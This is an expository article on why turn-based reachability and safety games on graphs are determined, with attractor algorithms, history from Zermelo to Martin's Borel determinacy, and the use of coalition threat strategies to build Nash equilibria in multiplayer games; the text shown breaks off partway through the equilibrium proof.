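# Determinacy of turn-based reachability and safety games, and its use in multi-player games

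## What are turn-based reachability and safety games, and what does it mean for a game to be determined?

In a turn-based game on a graph, the players move a shared token along the edges of a directed graph. Each vertex belongs to one player, who chooses the next edge when the token is there. Play continues forever, and the token's infinite path determines who wins. In a reachability game, one player wins if the token reaches a target set of vertices at least once, and her opponent wins if it always stays outside that set. For the opponent, this is a safety game. A two-player game is determined if, from every starting vertex, one of the players has a strategy that wins whatever the other does. Turn-based reachability and safety games are determined, and much of the theory of graph games with three or more players relies on this fact.

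Computer scientists study these games mainly to check and build systems that must react to an environment they do not control. Thomas (2002), in *Infinite Games and Verification*, treats a control component as one player and its environment as the other. The winning condition is the specification, and a winning strategy is a correct controller. Bloem, Chatterjee and Jobstmann (2018), in *Graph games and reactive synthesis*, review how to construct such a controller automatically from a specification. Checking works similarly. Grädel (2018), in *Logic and Games WS 2018/2019*, describes how a logical formula holds in a structure exactly when a player called Verifier can win a certain game against a player called Falsifier. These games assume a hostile opponent. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, gives the example of a hydroelectric dam, where a controller obtained by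 machine learning offers only statistical assurance, so the designer does better to treat the weather as an enemy trying to cause a flood. This assumption fits badly when the dam is one producer on a power grid, among competitors and customers with goals of their own. Alluwaym, Main and Schewe (2026), in *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games*, argue more generally that treating every component of a system as the adversary of the rest can be too restrictive, since it rules out cooperation.

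### The token game

The board is an arena: a finite directed graph with a set V of vertices, each of which belongs to one player and has at least one outgoing edge. The condition on edges means that nobody ever gets stuck. Where a real process would stop, the modeller puts a loop from the vertex to itself, and the token circles there for the rest of time. (Grädel keeps the dead ends instead, and a player who must move and cannot has lost.)

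A play is the infinite path that the token follows, written ρ = ρ₀ρ₁ρ₂…, and a history is a finite prefix of a play. Real systems don't run forever, but Brice argues that nobody can put a sensible upper bound on the number of power requests a dam will receive in its working life, so it is easier to ask for a guarantee that holds for any number of requests.

For example, in one part of Brice's dam game, the dam player starts at a vertex called High Release?, where she can release water, which moves the token to Medium, or hold it back, which moves the token to High. At High, the choice belongs to her opponent, who represents the weather and the grid operator's requests. He can leave the token at High, move it to Flood, where it stays, or move it to High Supply?, where she can sell electricity to bring the level back to Medium.

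A strategy is a complete plan for one player. It covers every history that ends at one of her vertices, including histories that will never come about. Strategies differ in whether they use chance and in how much of the past they use:

- A pure strategy names one move for each history. "Hold the water back on the first visit to High Release?, and release it on every later visit" is pure, and to follow it the player has to remember something.
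- A mixed strategy names probabilities for the available moves instead.
- A memoryless strategy depends only on the current vertex. Tossing a coin at every visit to High Release? is memoryless, though it is not pure.
- A positional strategy is both pure and memoryless, like "always release at High Release?".

These terms follow Alluwaym and colleagues, but usage varies. For example, Ummels (2008), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Infinite Multiplayer Games*, calls any memoryless strategy positional, even a randomised one, so a theorem about positional strategies can mean different things in different papers.

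A player who owns ten vertices with two outgoing edges each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 positional strategies, which a computer could list. But if she can face a choice infinitely often, she has uncountably many pure strategies.

If Player 1 fixes a pure strategy σ and Player 2 fixes a pure strategy τ, then exactly one play from a starting vertex v follows both. We write this play as play(v, σ, τ).

### Reachability and safety

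An objective is a set of plays, namely those that count as a win for the player who holds it. The two simplest objectives each need only a set of vertices to describe them. For a target set T and a safe set S,

Reach(T) = { ρ : ρₖ ∈ T for some k ≥ 0 }

Safe(S) = { ρ : ρₖ ∈ S for every k ≥ 0 }.

A play that never visits T always stays in V∖T, the set of all other vertices, so every play belongs to exactly one of Reach(T) and Safe(V∖T). A reachability game for one player is therefore a safety game for the other. *Reachability and Safety Games under TSO Semantics* (2024) describes the conversion as taking the complement of the winning set and swapping the players' roles. In the dam game, the dam player has the objective Safe(V∖{Flood}) and her opponent has Reach({Flood}). Any general result about reachability games also holds for safety games, with the players' roles swapped.

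The two objectives differ in when the result becomes known. A player with a reachability objective wins at a definite moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the win. A player with a safety objective can also lose at a definite moment, but to win she must avoid losing forever, so her win is never settled at any finite stage.

The duality also depends on the two objectives being exact complements, not merely in conflict. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) notes that if both players have targets of their own, neither wins an infinite play. Grädel gives a small game in which neither player can force a win from either of two middle positions. To build such a game, let Player 1 own a vertex x, from which she can move to y or to Player 2's target, and let Player 2 own y, from which he can move to x or to Player 1's target. Leaving the cycle hands the opponent the win,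 so if both play well, they pass the token back and forth forever and the game is a draw. When one player has a reachability objective and the other has the matching safety objective, draws cannot occur, because the safety player wins every play that never reaches the target.

### Winning regions and determinacy

A player's strategy is winning from a vertex v if every play that starts at v and follows the strategy satisfies her objective. Her winning region is the set of vertices from which she has a winning strategy.

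The winning region of a safety player is usually smaller than her safe set. In the dam game, the vertex High is safe because no flood has happened yet, but it is outside the dam player's winning region. A drought or a well-timed power request may prevent the flood, but her opponent chooses the move at High and can go to Flood at once. The vertex High Release? is inside her winning region because she can release water there at every visit.

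Two opposing players cannot both have winning strategies from the same vertex. As *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) explains, if both players followed such strategies, the resulting play would have to both satisfy and fail Player 1's objective. So their winning regions never overlap.

Whether they cover the whole arena is a harder question. Write Ω for Player 1's objective. *The surprizing complexity of generalized reachability games* (2010) spells out what it means for a player to win from a vertex: there is a strategy such that, for all strategies of the opponent, the resulting play is a win. In symbols, Player 1 wins from v if

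∃σ ∀τ : play(v, σ, τ) ∈ Ω,

and Player 2 wins from v if

∃τ ∀σ : play(v, σ, τ) ∉ Ω.

Now suppose that Player 1 does not win from v. Negating her condition turns each quantifier into the other one and gives

∀σ ∃τ : play(v, σ, τ) ∉ Ω.

This means that every strategy σ of Player 1 loses to some reply τ. It does not yet mean that Player 2 has a winning strategy, because τ may depend on σ. The choice of τ may even use what Player 1 would do at histories that the token has not reached, which Player 2 cannot know during play. A winning strategy for Player 2 is a single τ, fixed in advance, that beats every σ.

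Bertrand and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors as an example of a game in which neither player has a winning strategy, since every fixed choice loses to some other choice. The players choose at the same time, so the game is not turn-based, but it shows that one player's lack of a winning strategy does not logically imply that the other player has one.

A two-player game is determined if the gap never opens, that is, if from every vertex one of the two players has a winning strategy. Thomas's version of the definition is that the winning region of one player is exactly the complement of the other's. In terms of quantifiers, determinacy is the claim that at every vertex

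∀σ ∃τ : play(v, σ, τ) ∉ Ω   implies   ∃τ ∀σ : play(v, σ, τ) ∉ Ω.

The converse implication needs no theorem, since a τ that defeats every σ is in particular a reply to each one.

Brice states the same property with numbers, which makes the role of order easier to see. Let μ be 1 if Player 1 wins the play and 0 if she loses it. Then determinacy at v is the equation

sup_σ inf_τ μ(play(v, σ, τ)) = inf_τ sup_σ μ(play(v, σ, τ)).

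On the left, Player 1 commits to a strategy and Player 2 responds knowing it. On the right, Player 2 commits first and Player 1 responds. Committing first never helps a player, so the left side is at most the right side in any game. In a determined game, committing first doesn't hurt either, so the two sides are equal.

If a game is determined, it is settled before play starts which of the two players can guarantee a win. A player in her winning region can still lose by playing badly, and we can know that a winning strategy exists without having found one.

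### Many players

The definitions of arena, play and strategy carry over unchanged to any number of players. Each vertex still has one owner, and each player i has her own objective Ωᵢ, either Reach(Tᵢ) for some target or Safe(Sᵢ) for some safe set. The players' objectives need no longer be complementary, so several players may win the same play, or none may.

A small example from Brice shows how this affects who wins. Adélaïde and then Barthélémy can sign a document. If both sign, both earn money; otherwise neither earns anything. The game graph has four vertices. Adélaïde owns the starting vertex a and moves to either b (she signs) or n (she refuses). Barthélémy owns b and moves to either s (both have signed) or n. The only edges leaving s and n are self-loops. Both players have the objective Reach({s}).

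The two players have the same interests, yet neither has a winning strategy from a, since each needs the other's signature. They can still win together, so asking who can force a win is less useful than asking which combinations of strategies are stable, meaning that no player has a reason to abandon her own strategy.

The standard answer is the Nash equilibrium. A strategy profile σ is a choice of one strategy for each player, and (σ₋ᵢ, τ) is the same profile after player i alone has switched to τ. If the strategies are pure, σ produces a single play from v, and σ is a Nash equilibrium from v if, for every player i and every strategy τ of hers,

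play(v, σ₋ᵢ, τ) ∈ Ωᵢ   implies   play(v, σ) ∈ Ωᵢ.

In a Nash equilibrium of a game with win-or-lose objectives, no losing player could have won by changing only her own strategy. Winners already have what they want, so only the losers need to be checked. With mixed strategies, no player can raise the probability that her objective holds by switching alone. Ummels observes that when the profile itself is pure, it is enough to check switches to pure strategies, because randomising would not help a lone deviator to win.

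The signing game has four pure profiles. If both players sign, both win, and the profile is an equilibrium. If Adélaïde signs and Barthélémy refuses, he loses but would have won by signing, so the profile is not an equilibrium. Nor is the profile in which she refuses and he is willing to sign, since she would have won by signing. The profile in which both refuse is an equilibrium. Adélaïde gains nothing by signing, because Barthélémy would then refuse, and he gains nothing by changing his plan, because his turn never comes. An equilibrium can therefore leave everyone losing in a game that everyone could have won.

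A two-player game with exactly opposed objectives is determined if and only if it has a pure Nash equilibrium from every vertex. If one player has a winning strategy from v, that strategy forms an equilibrium with any strategy of the other player, since the loser cannot win by deviating and the winner has no reason to deviate. If neither player has a winning strategy from v, then in every pair of pure strategies the loser could switch to a strategy that beats the winner's, so no pair is an equilibrium.

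## Why is every turn-based reachability and safety game determined?

A turn-based reachability game is determined because a simple procedure assigns every vertex to one player's winning region. The procedure works backwards from the target, collecting the vertices from which Player 1 can force the token into the target in one move, then those from which she needs two moves, and so on until there are no more to add. From every remaining vertex, Player 2 can keep the token away from the target forever.

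### Attractors and traps

Let T be Player 1's target, and let V₁ and V₂ be the sets of vertices that belong to Player 1 and Player 2. A successor of v is a vertex that an edge from v leads to. Following Bertrand and colleagues, define a sequence of sets by

Attr₀ = T

Attrₖ₊₁ = Attrₖ ∪ { v ∈ V₁ : some successor of v is in Attrₖ } ∪ { v ∈ V₂ : every successor of v is in Attrₖ }.

Player 1 needs only one good move at each of her own vertices, but every move from a Player 2 vertex must be good for her because Player 2 chooses it.

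The sets can only grow, and once a round adds no vertices, later rounds add none either. If the arena has n vertices and T is not empty, at most n − 1 rounds add vertices. The resulting set is the attractor of T, written Attr(T). The rank of a vertex in the attractor is the number of the round that added it, and target vertices have rank 0.

Player 1 wins from every vertex of the attractor by lowering the rank. When the token is at one of her vertices with rank k + 1, some successor lies in Attrₖ, and she moves there. When it is at one of Player 2's vertices with rank k + 1, all successors lie in Attrₖ, so every move he can make lowers the rank. The rank therefore drops with every move. Since a natural number cannot drop forever, the token reaches rank 0 and so is in T.

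Player 2 wins from every vertex outside the attractor. Let Y be the set of these vertices. Every successor of a Player 1 vertex in Y is also in Y, since a single successor in the attractor would put the vertex in the attractor. Every Player 2 vertex in Y has at least one successor in Y, since otherwise it would be in the attractor. A set with these two properties is called a trap for Player 1, because she cannot leave it if Player 2 always moves to a successor inside it. If Player 2 plays this way, the token stays in Y forever and never reaches the target.

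Every vertex lies either in the attractor or in the trap, so the game is determined. The proof also shows that each player has a single positional strategy that wins from every vertex in their winning region. The loser gains nothing by using memory or randomization, because the winner wins every play that follows her strategy.

Player 2 only has to stay inside his winning region to win, but Player 1 could stay inside hers forever and still lose. Suppose that she owns a vertex x with a loop to itself and an edge to the target. She can win from x, but she loses if she takes the loop forever. She avoids this by always moving to a vertex of lower rank.

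The rank also equals the length of the game if Player 1 tries to win as quickly as possible and Player 2 delays as long as possible. From a vertex of rank k + 1, Player 1 cannot move to a rank below k, and Player 2 can always move to rank k, so Player 2 can keep the rank from dropping by more than one per move.

We can also compute the trap directly. Grädel's *Logic and Games* (2016), an earlier edition of the lecture notes, starts from the whole safe set and repeatedly deletes Player 2's vertices with no successor left in the set and Player 1's vertices with some successor outside it. The vertices that are never deleted form Player 2's winning region. The successive sets are the complements of the sets Attrₖ, so this is the same calculation.

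### An example with six vertices

In the following arena the target is the single vertex t.

| Vertex | Owner | Successors | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | either player | t | 0 |
| v₁ | Player 1 | t, v₄ | 1 |
| v₂ | Player 2 | t, v₁ | 2 |
| v₃ | Player 1 | v₂, v₄ | 3 |
| v₄ | Player 2 | v₃, v₅ | none |
| v₅ | Player 1 | v₄ | none |

In round 1, v₁ joins because Player 1 can move from it to t. The vertex v₂ also has an edge to t, but Player 2 owns it and could go to v₁ instead, which is not yet in the set. In round 2, both successors of v₂ are in the set, so v₂ joins. In round 3, v₃ joins through its edge to v₂. Round 4 adds nothing, because Player 2 owns v₄ and can still go to v₅, whose only edge leads back to v₄.

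Player 1's winning strategy is to move from v₁ to t and from v₃ to v₂. Starting at v₃, the token reaches t in three moves if Player 2 moves from v₂ to v₁, and in two if he moves from v₂ to t. The trap is {v₄, v₅}, where Player 2's winning strategy is to always move from v₄ to v₅.

A path leads from v₅ to the target t through v₄, v₃ and v₂, so an ordinary graph search would find that t is reachable. But Player 1 can follow this path only if Player 2 chooses to move from v₄ to v₃. If he does, she can force a win, but if she then moves from v₃ to v₄, she is back in the trap.

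### Computing the winner

A program that follows the definition literally checks every edge in every round, which can take about n · m steps on an arena with n vertices and m edges. Keeping a counter for each of Player 2's vertices makes the number of steps proportional to m.

1. Give each of Player 2's vertices a counter, set to its number of successors. Put the target vertices in a queue, with rank 0.
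2. Take the first vertex u from the queue and look at each edge that leads into u from a vertex w without a rank.
3. If Player 1 owns w, give w the rank of u plus one and put it at the end of the queue.
4. If Player 2 owns w, lower the counter of w by one. When the counter reaches zero, every successor of w is in the attractor, so give w the rank of u plus one and put it at the end of the queue.
5. Stop when the queue is empty. The vertices without a rank form the trap.

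In the example, v₂ and v₄ each start with a counter of 2. Processing t gives v₁ rank 1 and lowers the counter of v₂ to 1. Processing v₁ lowers that counter to 0, so v₂ gets rank 2. Processing v₂ gives v₃ rank 3, and processing v₃ lowers the counter of v₄ to 1, where it stays. The program has examined six of the ten edges.

Each vertex enters the queue at most once, so the program processes each edge at most once. Bertrand and colleagues point out that the linear bound assumes a machine that can add one to a counter in a single step. On a Turing machine, the running time increases by a logarithmic factor because longer numbers take longer to handle.

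Grädel also shows that the problem is P-complete. This means that it can be solved in polynomial time, and that every other problem solvable in polynomial time can be translated into it using very little memory. Computer scientists generally believe that running many processors in parallel does not dramatically speed up solving such problems.

Grädel relates the game to a problem in logic, the satisfiability of Horn formulas. These are collections of rules of the form "if X₁ and … and Xₙ hold, then X holds", together with facts and with rules that forbid certain combinations. The example turns into the fact t and the rules

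t → v₁,  v₄ → v₁,  t ∧ v₁ → v₂,  v₂ → v₃,  v₄ → v₃,  v₃ ∧ v₅ → v₄,  v₄ → v₅.

Each edge from a Player 1 vertex gives a rule that derives the vertex from that one successor, while each Player 2 vertex gives a single rule that requires all its successors. Starting from t, we can derive v₁, v₂ and v₃. These three vertices and t form Player 1's winning region. We can never derive v₄ or v₅, because deriving either one requires deriving the other first.

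The translation also works in the opposite direction, producing a game in which two players argue over whether a statement has a proof. Player 1 defends the statement by choosing a rule that would establish it. Player 2 then challenges one of that rule's conditions, which Player 1 must defend in turn. Player 1 wins when she reaches a fact, and her winning strategies correspond to proofs.

### From chess to infinite arenas

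Writers on game theory often trace this result to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess. Chess fits the framework if we count endless play as a draw. We can define two reachability games on the chess positions, one in which White tries to checkmate Black and one in which Black tries to checkmate White. Because the first game is determined, either White can force a win or Black can avoid losing. The same holds for the second game with the colors swapped. So either one player can force a win, or both can force at least a draw.

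Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated Zermelo's paper into English and compared it with later accounts. They found that the statement about chess is close to something in the paper but covers only a minor part of it. Zermelo used sets of possible continuations to define when White can force a win or a draw from a position, but he left open which case applies to the starting position. He was mainly interested in how many moves a player in a winning position needs to win, and he claimed that she never needs more moves than there are positions.

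He argued that a longer win would have to pass through some position twice, and that White could have won sooner by playing at the first visit as she did at the second. Dénes Kőnig noticed in 1927 that this assumes Black would also play at the first visit as he did at the second. Zermelo supplied a new proof in an appendix to Kőnig's paper. The attractor construction avoids the difficulty because the rank drops with every move, whatever Black does, so no position can come up twice.

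Bertrand and colleagues, like many textbooks, credit Zermelo with backward induction, the method of solving a game from its end positions back to its beginning, but Schwalbe and Walker found that he did not use it in his paper. They date the first proof by this method to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book.

Kőnig, prompted by von Neumann, studied games with infinitely many positions, such as chess on an infinite board. He proved that if each position allows only finitely many moves, a player who can force a win from a position can do so within some fixed number of moves.

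Without this condition the bound can fail. Suppose that Player 2 owns a vertex c and can move from it to any of the vertices d₁, d₂, d₃, …, and that the only edge from dₙ leads to dₙ₋₁, where d₀ is the target. If he moves to dₙ, the token reaches the target after n more moves, so Player 1 wins from c, but no fixed number of moves is enough for every choice of n. Since dₙ has rank n, each of the sets Attr₀, Attr₁, Attr₂, … contains only finitely many successors of c, so none of them contains c. If we stopped at these sets, we would place c outside the attractor, although all its successors are inside.

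The remedy is to number the rounds with ordinals, which continue past the natural numbers. After 0, 1, 2, … comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Let Attr_ω be the union of all the sets Attrₖ. All successors of c are in Attr_ω, so the next round adds c, giving it rank ω + 1. In general, each round adds vertices as before, and at ordinals such as ω, which have no immediate predecessor, we take the union of everything so far. The process must end because the vertices form a set, so there are not enough of them to add a new one at every ordinal.

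The proof then works as it did on finite arenas. If Player 1 follows her strategy, every move from a vertex in the attractor still lowers the rank. A strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, even if it starts at an infinite ordinal. From c, for example, the rank drops from ω + 1 to some natural number n, and Player 2 chooses how large n is. The argument for the trap does not change. If each of Player 2's vertices has finitely many successors, we never have to go beyond ω, because a finite set of finite ranks has a largest element.

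László Kalmár worked out most of this in 1928–29. According to Schwalbe and Walker, he described a player's winning positions as the smallest set that contains every position from which she can move into the set and every position from which all her opponent's moves lead into it. This set is the attractor. Kalmár also bounded the length of a win by an ordinal, and he distinguished strategies that depend only on the current position from those that use the whole history. He proved that every position is either winning for one of the players or a draw, and that strategies depending only on the current position are always enough.

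### Gale and Stewart's argument

David Gale and F. M. Stewart published a different proof in 1953. *Games with Perfect Information* (Mycielski, 1992) describes their paper as the first published on general infinite games of this kind. In a Gale–Stewart game, two players take turns choosing elements of a set A, which produces an infinite sequence. Player 1 wins if the sequence belongs to a given winning set. The game doesn't need a graph, and the winning set can be any set of infinite sequences of elements of A.

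An objective is open if every play that satisfies it has a finite beginning whose continuations all satisfy it. It is closed if its complement is open. Reachability objectives are open, since a play that has visited the target satisfies the objective however it continues, and safety objectives are closed. Gale and Stewart proved that every game with an open or closed objective is determined.

Suppose Player 1 has an open objective and no winning strategy from the start. We call a history safe for Player 2 if Player 1 has no winning strategy from there.

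- If a history is safe and it is Player 1's turn, every move leads to a safe history. Otherwise she could move to an unsafe one and win from there.
- If a history is safe and it is Player 2's turn, at least one move leads to a safe history. Otherwise Player 1 would have a winning strategy after each of his moves, and together these would form a winning strategy from the current history.
- Player 2 always picks a move that leads to a safe history, so every history in the play is safe.
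- If Player 1 won the play, some history in it would already have settled her win. From that history any strategy of hers wins, so the history would not be safe. Hence Player 2 wins.

On an arena with a reachability objective, this strategy does the same thing as the trap strategy. Gale and Stewart's proof is shorter and covers more games, but it does not give a way to find the safe histories, whereas the attractor construction does.

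The proof uses the axiom of choice, which allows one member to be picked from each of infinitely many non-empty sets without a rule. At the second step, Player 1 must pick a winning strategy for each of Player 2's possibly infinitely many moves. At the third step, Player 2 must pick a safe move at each of infinitely many histories. If the vertices of a graph are numbered 0, 1, 2, …, the attractor construction avoids both uses, because each player can pick the lowest-numbered suitable successor.

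For arbitrary sets of moves, determinacy requires the axiom of choice. Given any family of non-empty sets, let Player 1 name a set from the family and Player 2 then name a member of it. Player 2 loses only if he fails to name one. Player 1 has no winning strategy, since every set she can name has a member. If the game is determined, Player 2 therefore has a winning strategy, which picks a member from every set in the family. So if all such games are determined, the axiom of choice holds. One way to avoid the axiom is to let a strategy specify a set of allowed moves instead of a single move. Set theorists call this a quasi-strategy, and Player 2's would allow every safe move.

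### Games that are not determined

A game can be undetermined even if the players take turns and know all past moves. Gale and Stewart used the axiom of choice to construct such a game, and Grädel gives two constructions.

In the simpler one to describe, the players take turns choosing 0 or 1. Each player has as many strategies as there are real numbers, and each strategy is compatible with equally many plays. The axiom of choice lets us arrange all the strategies in a transfinite list so that fewer strategies come before any given entry than there are real numbers. We go through the list and decide who wins which plays. For each strategy of Player 1, we pick a play that follows it and that we have not yet given to her, and we give this play to Player 2. For each strategy of Player 2, we do the same with the roles swapped. Such a play always exists, because at every stage we have given out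 fewer plays than each strategy allows. Any plays left over can go to Player 2. Every strategy then loses at least one play, so neither player has a winning strategy.

In the second construction, the players take turns naming increasingly large natural numbers, and whoever fails to increase the number loses. Each player collects the numbers between the opponent's last number and her own next one, and Player 1 also collects everything below her first number. The winner depends on an ultrafilter, which classifies every set of natural numbers as large or small. Exactly one of any set and its complement is large, the overlap of two large sets is large, and, for the ultrafilter in this game, every finite set is small. The player whose collection is large wins.

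Suppose Player 1 had a winning strategy. Player 2 could then play against it on two boards at once. Player 1 opens both boards with the same number x₀. On the first board, Player 2 answers with any larger number x₁, and Player 1 replies with x₂. Player 2 then plays x₂ on the second board as his answer to x₀, Player 1 replies there with x₃, and Player 2 copies x₃ back to the first board. He keeps copying each reply to the other board in this way. Player 1 wins on both boards, so both her collections are large. This is a contradiction, because they overlap only in the numbers below x₀, which form a finite set. A similar argument rules out a winning strategy for Player 2.

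Both constructions depend on the axiom of choice, and neither produces a winning condition that can be expressed in the usual logics for specifying systems.

### Beyond reachability

Many objectives that occur in practice lie between open objectives and these artificial ones. A Büchi objective, for example, requires the token to visit a set F infinitely often. In general it is neither open nor closed, because no finite history guarantees it or rules it out. But it is the intersection of countably many open objectives, namely "visit F at least once", "visit F at least twice" and so on.

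On a finite arena, attractors are also enough to solve Büchi games. Bertrand and colleagues compute Player 1's attractor of F. If it contains every vertex, she wins everywhere by repeatedly forcing a visit to F. Otherwise, Player 2 can avoid F forever from the remaining vertices, and he also wins from any vertex where he can force the token into them. The procedure removes all these vertices and starts again on the smaller arena. Player 2 cannot leave this arena, so Player 1 can play there as if the removed vertices did not exist. There are at most n repetitions, each taking time proportional to m.

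Work on such games grew out of a problem that the logician Alonzo Church posed in 1957, which was to construct a system that satisfies a given specification relating a stream of inputs to a stream of outputs. Bertrand and colleagues credit a 1965 report by Robert McNaughton with the idea of treating the problem as a game between the system and its environment. Lawrence Landweber found an error in McNaughton's proof and told him, and McNaughton left it to Landweber to publish a complete solution. J. Richard Büchi and Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 for specifications in monadic second-order logic, which can express every condition that a finite automaton on infinite sequences can check.

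Such conditions can require a player to use memory. Grädel's example has three vertices in a row, all belonging to one player, who must visit each of them infinitely often. At the middle vertex she must sometimes go left and sometimes right, so no positional strategy wins, but remembering which end she visited last is enough. On finite arenas, finite memory always suffices for these conditions. Reachability and safety games are unusual in that neither player ever needs memory.

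Set theorists asked how complicated a winning set can be before determinacy fails. Borel sets are the sets built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. *Determinacy of Adversarial Gowers Games* credits the first determinacy proofs to Gale and Stewart for open sets, Philip Wolfe for countable intersections of open sets, and Morton Davis for countable unions of such intersections. In 1975 Donald Martin proved that every game with a Borel winning set is determined. As Grädel notes, this covers the conditions that monadic second-order logic can express. These conditions are finite combinations of sets at the second level of the Borel hierarchy, so Martin's theorem is far stronger than verification normally requires. The theorem gives neither an algorithm nor a bound on the memory that a winning strategy needs.

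The proof cannot simply follow the construction of Borel sets, because the union of two winning sets may give an undetermined game even if each set alone gives a determined one. As Manthe (2025) explains in *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean*, Martin's later proof, published in 1985, avoids this problem by replacing the original game with a larger one in which the winner is clear after finitely many moves. Every strategy in the larger game translates into a strategy for the same player in the original game, and winning strategies stay winning. Since the larger game is determined, so is the original.

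For a closed winning set, the players of the larger game reveal their plans at the start. Player 1 announces her opening move and a quasi-strategy that she will follow. Player 2 then either names a finite continuation, compatible with her quasi-strategy, after which he is certain to win, or announces a quasi-strategy of his own with which he is certain to lose. The opening moves therefore decide the winner. For a countable union, Martin simplifies the sets one at a time by building successively larger games. These approach a limiting game in which the union is open, and the argument for closed sets then completes the proof.

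Simplifying a game in this way makes it much larger. If the original game has a set A of possible moves, simplifying one closed set requires as many moves as A has subsets. More complicated Borel sets require repeating this step more often, and over all Borel sets the number of repetitions runs through all the countable ordinals. This growth is unavoidable, because even before Martin's proof, Harvey Friedman had shown that Borel determinacy requires much stronger axioms of set theory than most theorems do.

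Martin's book draft *Determinacy of Infinitely Long Games* (2020) organises the subject by the axioms needed to prove determinacy. Second-order arithmetic (a theory of natural numbers and sets of natural numbers), or a slightly stronger theory, is enough for the first few levels of the Borel hierarchy. Proving determinacy for all Borel sets requires ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Larger classes of sets require additional axioms asserting that very large infinite sets exist.

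### Proofs checked by computer

Mathematicians have checked several of these results with proof assistants, programs that verify every step of a proof. In *Gale-Stewart Games*, Joosten (2021) formalised the theorem for closed games in the proof assistant Isabelle. The proof has the same two parts as the argument above. If her opponent has no winning strategy, a player has a "defensive" strategy, and if her objective is closed, every defensive strategy wins. Joosten proved the first part for games of any fixed length, finite or infinite. The theorem for finite games follows from the one for closed games, because all finite games are closed.

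Manthe formalised Borel determinacy in Lean, another proof assistant, and was the first to formalise determinacy for any class of games beyond the closed ones. Less than half of the project's approximately 5,000 lines of code define games and strategies and establish their basic properties, and most of the rest formalise Martin's proof.

Manthe replaced Martin's induction through the levels of the Borel hierarchy with a direct induction on how a Borel set is built. This required a stronger induction hypothesis, that the simplification remains possible even after one replaces the game with a larger one. Simplifying closed games was the most involved part, because two moves in the larger game contain whole strategies. *Borel Determinacy* (Buffard, Levrel and Mayo, 2024) gives a shorter proof for human readers, based on Martin's book and on ideas of Yiannis Moschovakis and A. J. Hurkens.

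Lean's logic is slightly stronger than ZFC, which is enough to prove Martin's theorem. Unless Lean is inconsistent, proving determinacy for analytic sets, which include all Borel sets and more, requires additional axioms.

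## How do two-player winning strategies give a Nash equilibrium among many players?

Every turn-based game in which each player has a reachability or safety objective has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, for any number of players and any starting position. To prove this, we define a two-player game for each player, in which all the others give up their own objectives and work together to make her lose. Like every two-player reachability or safety game, it is determined. The players then agree on a play, and if one of them departs from it, the others switch to the strategy that defeats her in her two-player game.

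Nash's theorem does not cover these games, so it is not obvious that an equilibrium exists. As Brice notes, the theorem concerns matrix games, where all players choose once and at the same time, and it requires that players may randomise. On a graph, a player can have infinitely many strategies, and then even a lone player may have no best one. *Multiplayer Cost Games with Simple Nash Equilibria* (Brihaye, De Pril and Schewe, 2012) gives an example in which a player can keep the token at a vertex A as long as she likes before moving it to B, where it stays. Her cost is 1/n if she leaves after n turns and infinite if she never leaves. For any n, leaving later would lower her cost, so this game has no equilibrium.

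### One coalition game for each player

The coalition game of player i is played on the same arena. Player i keeps her vertices and her objective Ωᵢ. A single opponent, the coalition, controls all the other vertices and wins exactly when Ωᵢ fails, regardless of the other players' own objectives. We write Wᵢ for player i's winning region in this game.

If her objective is Reach(Tᵢ), then Wᵢ is her attractor of Tᵢ. If it is Safe(Sᵢ), the coalition is the player with a target, namely V∖Sᵢ, and Wᵢ consists of the vertices outside the coalition's attractor of that target. Either way, the attractor construction gives

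- a positional strategy σᵢ with which player i wins from every vertex in Wᵢ, and
- a positional strategy κᵢ with which the coalition wins from every vertex outside Wᵢ.

In a game with n players and m edges, solving all the coalition games takes a number of steps proportional to n · m.

For games with numerical payoffs, Brice also merges the other players into one adversary, and defines a player's value as the best payoff she can ensure whatever the others do. In a win-or-lose game, her value is 1 inside Wᵢ and 0 outside it.

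The regions W₁, …, Wₙ can overlap, unlike the winning regions of two opposed players. If a vertex lies in both W₁ and W₂, then Player 1 and Player 2 each have a strategy that wins from it whatever the other players do, so both win if both use these strategies. A vertex can also lie in none of the regions.

### Building the equilibrium

Let v₀ be the starting vertex. The construction has four steps.

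1. Solve the coalition game of every player i, which gives Wᵢ, σᵢ and κᵢ.
2. Give every player a fixed move at each of her vertices. Inside Wᵢ, player i uses the move of σᵢ. Outside Wᵢ, she can pick any move.
3. Let the token run from v₀ according to these moves. The result is the agreed play ρ. Since the moves depend only on the current vertex, the token starts to repeat itself on a finite arena after at most as many moves as there are vertices.
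4. Define the threat strategies. As long as the token has followed ρ, each player makes the next move of ρ. If player j is the first to depart, by moving the token from one of her vertices to a vertex other than the next one on ρ, all the other players switch to κⱼ and use it for the rest of the game.

Player j's moves after her own departure don't matter, so she can keep to her fixed moves. Later departures by other players don't matter either, because only the first player to depart is punished. Brihaye and colleagues formalise this with a punishment function, which assigns each history either "nobody" or the name of the first player to depart. Once the value is a name, it stays the same as the history continues. They give each player in a k-player game one main strategy for the agreed play and k − 1 minor strategies, one against each of the other players.

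If everybody uses the threat strategies, nobody departs and the token follows ρ.

### Why no loser can gain by departing

The players who win ρ have nothing to gain by changing strategy, so we only need to consider a player j who loses it. Suppose she changes her strategy while the others keep theirs. If the token still follows ρ, she still loses. Otherwise she leaves ρ at one of her own vertices v by moving to some vertex v′, and from then on the others play κⱼ. We have to show that she also loses this new play.

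Suppose that player j has a reachability objective. Since she loses ρ, it never visits her target Tⱼ. It never visits Wⱼ either, because she would have followed σⱼ once the token reached Wⱼ, and σⱼ takes the token from any vertex of Wⱼ to Tⱼ. Since v is on ρ, it lies outside Wⱼ. The vertex v′ also lies outside Wⱼ, because she owns v, and if she could win from v′, she could win from v by moving there. Her coalition game is determined, so the coalition wins from v′, and its strategy κⱼ keeps the token out of Tⱼ from then on. The token did not visit Tⱼ before she left ρ either, so she loses.

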